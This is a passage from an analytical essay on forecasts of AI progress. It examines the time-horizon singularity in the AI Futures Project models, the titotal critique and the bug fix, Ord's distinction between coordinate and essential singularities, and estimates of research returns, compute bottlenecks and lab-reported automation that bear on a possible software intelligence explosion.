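The table uses months for simplicity, but the model measures each doubling in effective compute. In the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute than the last. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a first doubling that takes four months uses 0.39 orders of magnitude, and the horizon becomes infinite after 3.9 orders of magnitude, when effective compute is about 8,300 times its starting level.

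This singularity would occur even without feedback. If people did all the research and effective compute grew exponentially, the horizon would still become infinite when effective compute reached the critical level. The rule for stacked trends doesn't prevent this, because the modellers chose a function for the horizon that becomes infinite at a finite input, rather than a sum or product of the inputs.

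The model treats feedback separately. AI speeds up the research that raises effective compute, which changes when the critical level is reached. Lifland also expects growth in the inputs to slow within a few years if AI hasn't automated much by then, since neither spending on chips nor the number of researchers can keep growing at recent rates. If each order of magnitude of effective compute took twice as long, 40 months would become 80. A date from this curve therefore relies on a claim about how ability depends on effective compute and a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, and either could be wrong on its own.

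### The dispute with titotal

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the timeline models. One complaint was that the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the current horizon. In the models, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes, if both started with the same doubling time.

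AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the calculation but disputes what it implies. If the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, a much lower horizon should come with a much longer doubling time. The whole curve should then shift to the right and reach infinity later.

The reply is right about the mathematics. The blow-up time of any power law depends only on p and the current growth rate, so titotal's example would apply to every simple hyperbola. But the reply also implies a claim about the past, when horizons were shorter. Horizons rose about 4,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-5, or 12 doublings. Running the rule backwards from a final doubling time of four months, with d = 0.9, that rise should have taken about 8.4 years, but it took 6.5. With d = 0.93 it would have taken 6.6 years, and with a constant four-month doubling time only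 4. A mild acceleration therefore fits the length of the series well, but so would a step from slow growth to fast growth.

Another of titotal's criticisms was that the model fitted earlier data badly when run backwards. AI Futures Project traced much of this to a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. Fixing the bug made the superexponential version fit the past much better and the exponential version fit worse. The group admits that they were lucky, since they hadn't checked the model against past data before publishing. They also argue that such checks shouldn't constrain the forecast too strongly, because METR's series joins three sets of tasks with different properties, and they distrust its earliest points.

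Some of that distrust is reasonable. The series combines different tests as well as different AI systems, and a change of test can alter the curve's shape just as a change of technology can. But discounting the early points also discounts most of the evidence that growth has accelerated. The authors agree that the recent speed-up is not strong evidence for superexponential growth, and they say they rely mainly on conceptual arguments.

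With Lifland's parameters, fixing the bug made the forecast's median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. All the corrections and improvements together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters describe revisions of this size as normal in a new field, and argue that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. That may be true, but a shift of more than two years within months of publication also shows that the original date deserved little weight.

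One of Titotal's criticisms was that curves with very different futures can fit the same past data. Titotal plotted several, and AI Futures Project agreed that they all fit.

### Why time horizons might become infinite

The main conceptual argument starts from Kwa and colleagues' point that an AI system able to do every task people can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon. AI Futures Project adds that AI must finish a task as quickly as a typical professional and with a proportionate share of computing power. A longer task therefore gives AI more time as well as more to do. AI's success rate might then rise with task length, or fall but level off above 80%. Either would make the 80% horizon infinite. If success eventually fell below 80%, but only on extremely long tasks, the horizon would be very long but finite. AI Futures Project thinks this last case is less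 likely but still possible.

In one thought experiment, human programmers run at 100 times normal speed. They could attempt a task 100 times in the time allowed for it, so a 2% chance of success per attempt would give them an 87% chance overall. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmers can recognise a success. Independence seems doubtful for long projects, where the same gap in knowledge could spoil every attempt.

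Even if the horizon must become infinite at some finite level of effective compute, its growth before that point could be almost exactly exponential. AI Futures Project acknowledges this but thinks an abrupt change is unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that if his theory is right, AI's success rate should start to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, though he said this may not be happening yet. Checking for this flattening is a better test than the trend in horizons alone, because the flattening is supposed to be what makes the horizon infinite.

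The other argument for acceleration is about skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly means acquiring many separate pieces of knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly means getting better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which help with every part of a long project. Later doublings of task length should therefore need less progress than earlier ones. A reasonable objection is that long projects leave far fewer examples to learn from, and that their mistakes can take months to show up. The argument is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't determine how much.

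Lifland tried to estimate d from his own experience of coding. He judged how hard it is to go from one hour to four, from one week to four and from one year to four, without first working out what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the hours with the weeks gave a d of 0.93, and comparing the weeks with the years gave 0.7. His judgements therefore don't fit a constant d, and he expects substantial acceleration to begin only when horizons reach weeks or months. METR's suite can't measure horizons that long, so existing data can't test the part of the curve that matters most.

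### The later model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, replaced the AI 2027 models. It keeps the rule of ever-shorter doublings, with a median d of 0.92. Lifland has raised his probability of superexponential growth, which implies an eventual infinity, from 45% to about 90%. Yet the new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models, in large part because it projects that AI will speed up research less before that point.

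The result still depends heavily on d. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing d alone can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. It describes that sensitivity as excessive and offers a model with 8 parameters in place of the AI Futures Model's 33. A forecast with fewer parameters is easier to check, but whether doublings will get shorter remains uncertain, and the choice of equation may only hide that uncertainty.

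Lifland's intuitions about d for the same tasks span too wide a range to fix a singularity date. If the first doubling takes five and a half months, close to the authors' estimate in December 2025, the singularity arrives in 6.5 years with d = 0.93 and in 1.5 years with d = 0.7.

### Infinities that come from the measure

An infinite time horizon would not require infinite intelligence. Ord compares it to the average time between failures, another measure that can harmlessly become infinite. He borrows a distinction from physics between an essential singularity, a feature of the thing itself, and a coordinate singularity, which comes from how people describe it. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, a quantity became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates removed this infinity, whereas no change of coordinates removes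 the one at the centre.

Average time between failures has a coordinate singularity, but whether it gets there depends on how the failure rate declines. In the earlier example, the failure rate fell from 10% by two percentage points a year, so it reached zero in year five and the average became infinite. If the failure rate halved every year instead, the average number of tasks per failure would double from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, and never become infinite. Both systems start at the same average, but the first has the lower average until about two months before it becomes infinite.

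A measurement can also be infinite only because the test is too short. If an AI system passes all 200 tasks in a test, its measured number of tasks per failure is infinite. But a system that fails 1.5% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 200 tasks in a row, so the true number could be as low as 67.

Even a true infinity on METR's measure would apply only to the kinds of task in the test. Ord points out that an AI system that reached it might still be unable to keep learning from experience, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Another system that reached it could be much more capable on the same kinds of task, solving harder problems or using far less computing power, and the measure could not distinguish between the two.

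Even infinite effective compute could leave gaps in what AI can do. Much recent progress comes from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically. Ord suggests that progress on problems without such a check might level off however much computing power is available. Efficiency could then reach a singularity while a broader measure of ability stayed finite.

AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has a best guess that Epoch AI's index will rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, while the time horizon will become infinite at a finite level of effective compute. The index would still have an ordinary, finite score at that level. In Ord's terms the two measures are dissimilar, and in this forecast it is the time horizon that becomes infinite, not AI ability in general.

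## Whether AI research has the feedback that a hyperbola needs

Moore's law kept to its trend only because the chip industry kept adding researchers. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Growth that appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart can therefore depend on a large increase in research effort, which in this case came from people rather than from the chips.

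The same figures give an estimate of how hard progress was getting. In Jones's research equation from the third section, technology A grows at the rate δL^λ A^(−β), where L is research labour. For this rate to stay constant while both L and A grow, λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A, so

λ/β = (growth rate of technology)/(growth rate of research effort)

From 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21.5 times on a two-year trend, while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, a ratio of about 5. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level and none of their work overlapped (λ = 1), density would have risen about 1,100-fold instead of 3-million-fold, and its doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight.

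Steady growth that depends on ever more researchers is not self-sustaining, because it slows when the hiring stops. Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research effort, r, and it also helps predict what would happen if machines did the research. If AI supplied all the research labour and nothing else were in short supply, the growth exponent p would be 1 + λ − β, as the third section explained, so p would be above 1 exactly when r is above 1. A return of 5 would be far above that threshold. The history of chips doesn't test this case, because better chips didn't automatically bring more chip researchers.

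### Estimates for software

For AI software, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency on a fixed task by the growth rate of the research workforce. Tadepalli gathers several published estimates and adds his own. The earliest comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which uses data on chess programs. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the rate of software improvement in several domains with the growth rate of research inputs. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate r for computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate it for computer vision and language models.

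| Source | Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none | 1 to 4 |

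Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the language-model range lies entirely above 1. The chess estimate is below 1, though its standard error of 0.15 leaves roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true value is above 1. These results make a blow-up plausible if AI takes over all the research and no other input runs short, but they are too uncertain to show that one would happen.

Tadepalli's estimate, from late October 2026, is the newest. He puts the growth of efficiency at 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5x, and the growth of research staff at 0.86, or about 2.4x. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07, and a fall of about 6% would take it below the threshold. With the same staff growth, the common figure of 3x a year for efficiency would give an r of 1.3, Epoch AI's best guess of 10x would give 2.7, and MIRI's 60x would give 4.8. The disagreement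 over efficiency in the second section made no difference to whether a stack of trends could reach a finite-time singularity, but it may determine whether growth with feedback could.

The division also assumes steady growth. After a burst of hiring, efficiency growth takes time to catch up, so an estimate made in the meantime is too low. Tadepalli's figure for staff growth largely covers the period since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

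When r is above 1, p also depends on λ, because p − 1 equals λ(1 − 1/r), and these data don't give λ separately. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 1, an r of 1.26 gives a p of 1.21. If λ is 0.5, p is only 1.10, and with the same starting growth rate the blow-up takes twice as long to arrive.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and no other bottleneck emerged. In an exact power law, the growth rate has risen tenfold when a tenth of the original time to the singularity remains, so the singularity would follow about two months later. The tenfold speedup would be important even if growth stopped following the power law before then.

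### When AI can do only part of the work

Full automation is a strong assumption, and Tadepalli tries to avoid it. In his model, AI can do a growing share of research tasks but never all of them. The tasks are complements, so being very good at some can't fully make up for being slow at others. He calls the share of tasks that AI can do its capability, and AI's output per unit of computing power its efficiency.

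Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for growth to accelerate indefinitely. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. With his baseline figure for how easily tasks substitute for one another, an AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows.

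The share of tasks that AI can do is not directly observable, so Tadepalli infers its growth from METR's time horizons. He assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He fits a curve to the lengths of METR's tasks, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from more training compute, he gets a return on capability of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

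When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency has the weaker return in 80% of cases, which is a more robust finding. Both returns exceed 1 in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

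His capability estimate depends on the assumption that tasks mostly from software and machine learning have the same spread of lengths as AI research as a whole. Research also includes long projects with no clear test of success, and AI may become able to do these more slowly than other tasks as its time horizon lengthens. However, if AI did all the research, the human bottleneck would disappear and his model would no longer apply.

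### The compute bottleneck

The most serious objection to software feedback is that automated researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. A thousand times as many automated researchers would achieve much less than a thousand times as much if they had to share the same chips.

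How much less depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Suppose that research output is 2LE/(L + E), where L is labour and E is compute for experiments, both starting at 1. Raising L alone by a factor of a thousand doesn't quite double output, and raising it further can't take output past 2, so the feedback must fade whatever r is. In a less severe case, each 1% of extra labour always raises research output by a third of a percent. A blow-up then requires r to exceed 3 instead of 1, and none of the central estimates in the table is that high. If labour can readily replace experiments, the threshold returns to 1 as labour becomes abundant.

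In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can substitute for compute, using changes in their relative prices at AI companies. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Chan and colleagues explain that the result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion.

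Chan and colleagues reply that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments to large training runs, and that further research could improve the extrapolation. This hope is reasonable, but the Transformer is a reason not to rely on it. As the second section described, the Transformer's advantage over the older design was four times as large at the top of the tested range as at the bottom, so a laboratory that could run only the smallest experiments would have badly underestimated it.

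Another problem is that efficiency depends on scale. If better algorithms help only in larger training runs, past efficiency growth came partly from growth in compute, and the estimate of r is too high for a world in which compute has stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a model in which algorithmic efficiency counts only up to the level of training compute. If compute is fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Better algorithms then add nothing more unless compute grows.

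Compute doesn't have to stay fixed. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, and AI can also help design them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links as a network in which progress in one sector raises progress in others. Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can sustain it together. According to Chan and colleagues, the model shows that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But this answer to the compute objection adds factories and power stations to the loop, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software one.

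### Is the loop closing?

The estimates of r describe what research could achieve if AI did it. Cunningham and colleagues examine how strong the feedback already is. They trace a loop in which a gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research leads to further gains in efficiency. The loop sustains its own acceleration if a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1%.

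They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). They take r to be 1, because efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The loop then passes the threshold if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

To test whether the feedback is strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the earlier model found no clear productivity gain from AI. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently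 strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

At 9% a point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56%. Such a loop can't blow up by itself, but if it stayed at that strength while outside inputs grew steadily, efficiency would grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' wider model, economic feedback would have to supply the remaining 0.44 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

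However, the conclusion is sensitive to r. The table shows the gain per index point that the loop would need at different values of r. For comparison, a fourfold productivity gain over the 16 points is 9% a point, and a twofold gain is 4%.

| r | Where the value comes from | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Chess programs | 19% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.89 | Language models | 8% |
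| 2.1 | Efficiency growing 10x a year, inputs 3x | 7% |

With either of the last two values, the fourfold figure would put the loop slightly above the threshold. The twofold figure, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would leave it below the threshold in every row. So the finding that the threshold has not been reached depends on staff overestimating their gains or on r being close to 1. Both are plausible but not certain.

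An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 17%, enough to pass even the 15% threshold. However, research labour is only part of research effort, so making researchers four times as productive raises total effort less than fourfold.

Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, also say that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues' calculation for this, so their claim does not add a second measurement.

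AI is doing much more of the work at the laboratories, according to their own figures. Chan and colleagues write that Anthropic reports that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

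Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. These findings are compatible, because the share of work that AI does is different from its effect on speed. If AI could do 26% of research tasks in unlimited quantity but couldn't help with the others, research output in Tadepalli's baseline model would rise at most about 2.2-fold. At 90% of tasks, the maximum would be about 370-fold. A company could therefore automate a good deal of its research before the pace changed much, and then see it change quickly, so the lack of a doubling so far is weak evidence about higher levels of automation.

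All these figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't easily check them. To calculate the 26%, Anthropic divided its research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks AI has yet to automate. Code shares are even harder to interpret, since a company can produce more code without discovering more. The most useful missing figures are the growth rate of efficiency inside the laboratories and the split of their spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

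A calculation for one company may also miss feedback across the industry. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organisations that share improvements and finds that the group can pass the threshold even when no single member does. Published research and staff who change employers could spread improvements between companies, though secrecy would weaken this feedback.

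### What local measurements can show

Even a precise measurement of today's feedback would not settle whether there is a singularity because, as Ord argues, it covers only a limited range. Suppose efficiency initially grows 3x a year, and p is 1.2 until efficiency has risen a thousandfold and 0.8 afterwards. Measurements in the first stage would correctly show the growth rate rising, but there would be no singularity. If the two values of p were swapped, measurements would correctly show the growth rate falling for the first 13 or 14 years, but efficiency would still become infinite about 32 years from the start.

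There are practical reasons to expect p to change. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that a system needs. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Some improvements also have natural limits. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that share. Automated researchers will probably find such gains first because they are easy to check, so early measurements of p could be higher than later ones. But p could also rise if AI learned to do the tasks that had been slowing research.

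Ord still counts a response above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against it. This evidence is weakest near the threshold, where small errors reverse the prediction, and most software estimates are near it. He also suggests looking at how the response has been changing and at how far and how quickly developers can shorten the loop. The loop time matters because a minimum would rule out a singularity whatever the value of r.

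Local measurements are more useful for questions about a limited range. Under the power law, growth becomes ten times as fast once efficiency has risen by a factor of 10^(1/(p − 1)). If λ is 1, that factor is about 130 for an r of 1.89 and about 70,000 for an r of 1.26. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. For growth to become ten times as fast, the relationship would therefore have to hold over a smaller range than AI research has already covered if r is 1.89, but over a range about a hundred times as large as the one already covered if r is 1.26.
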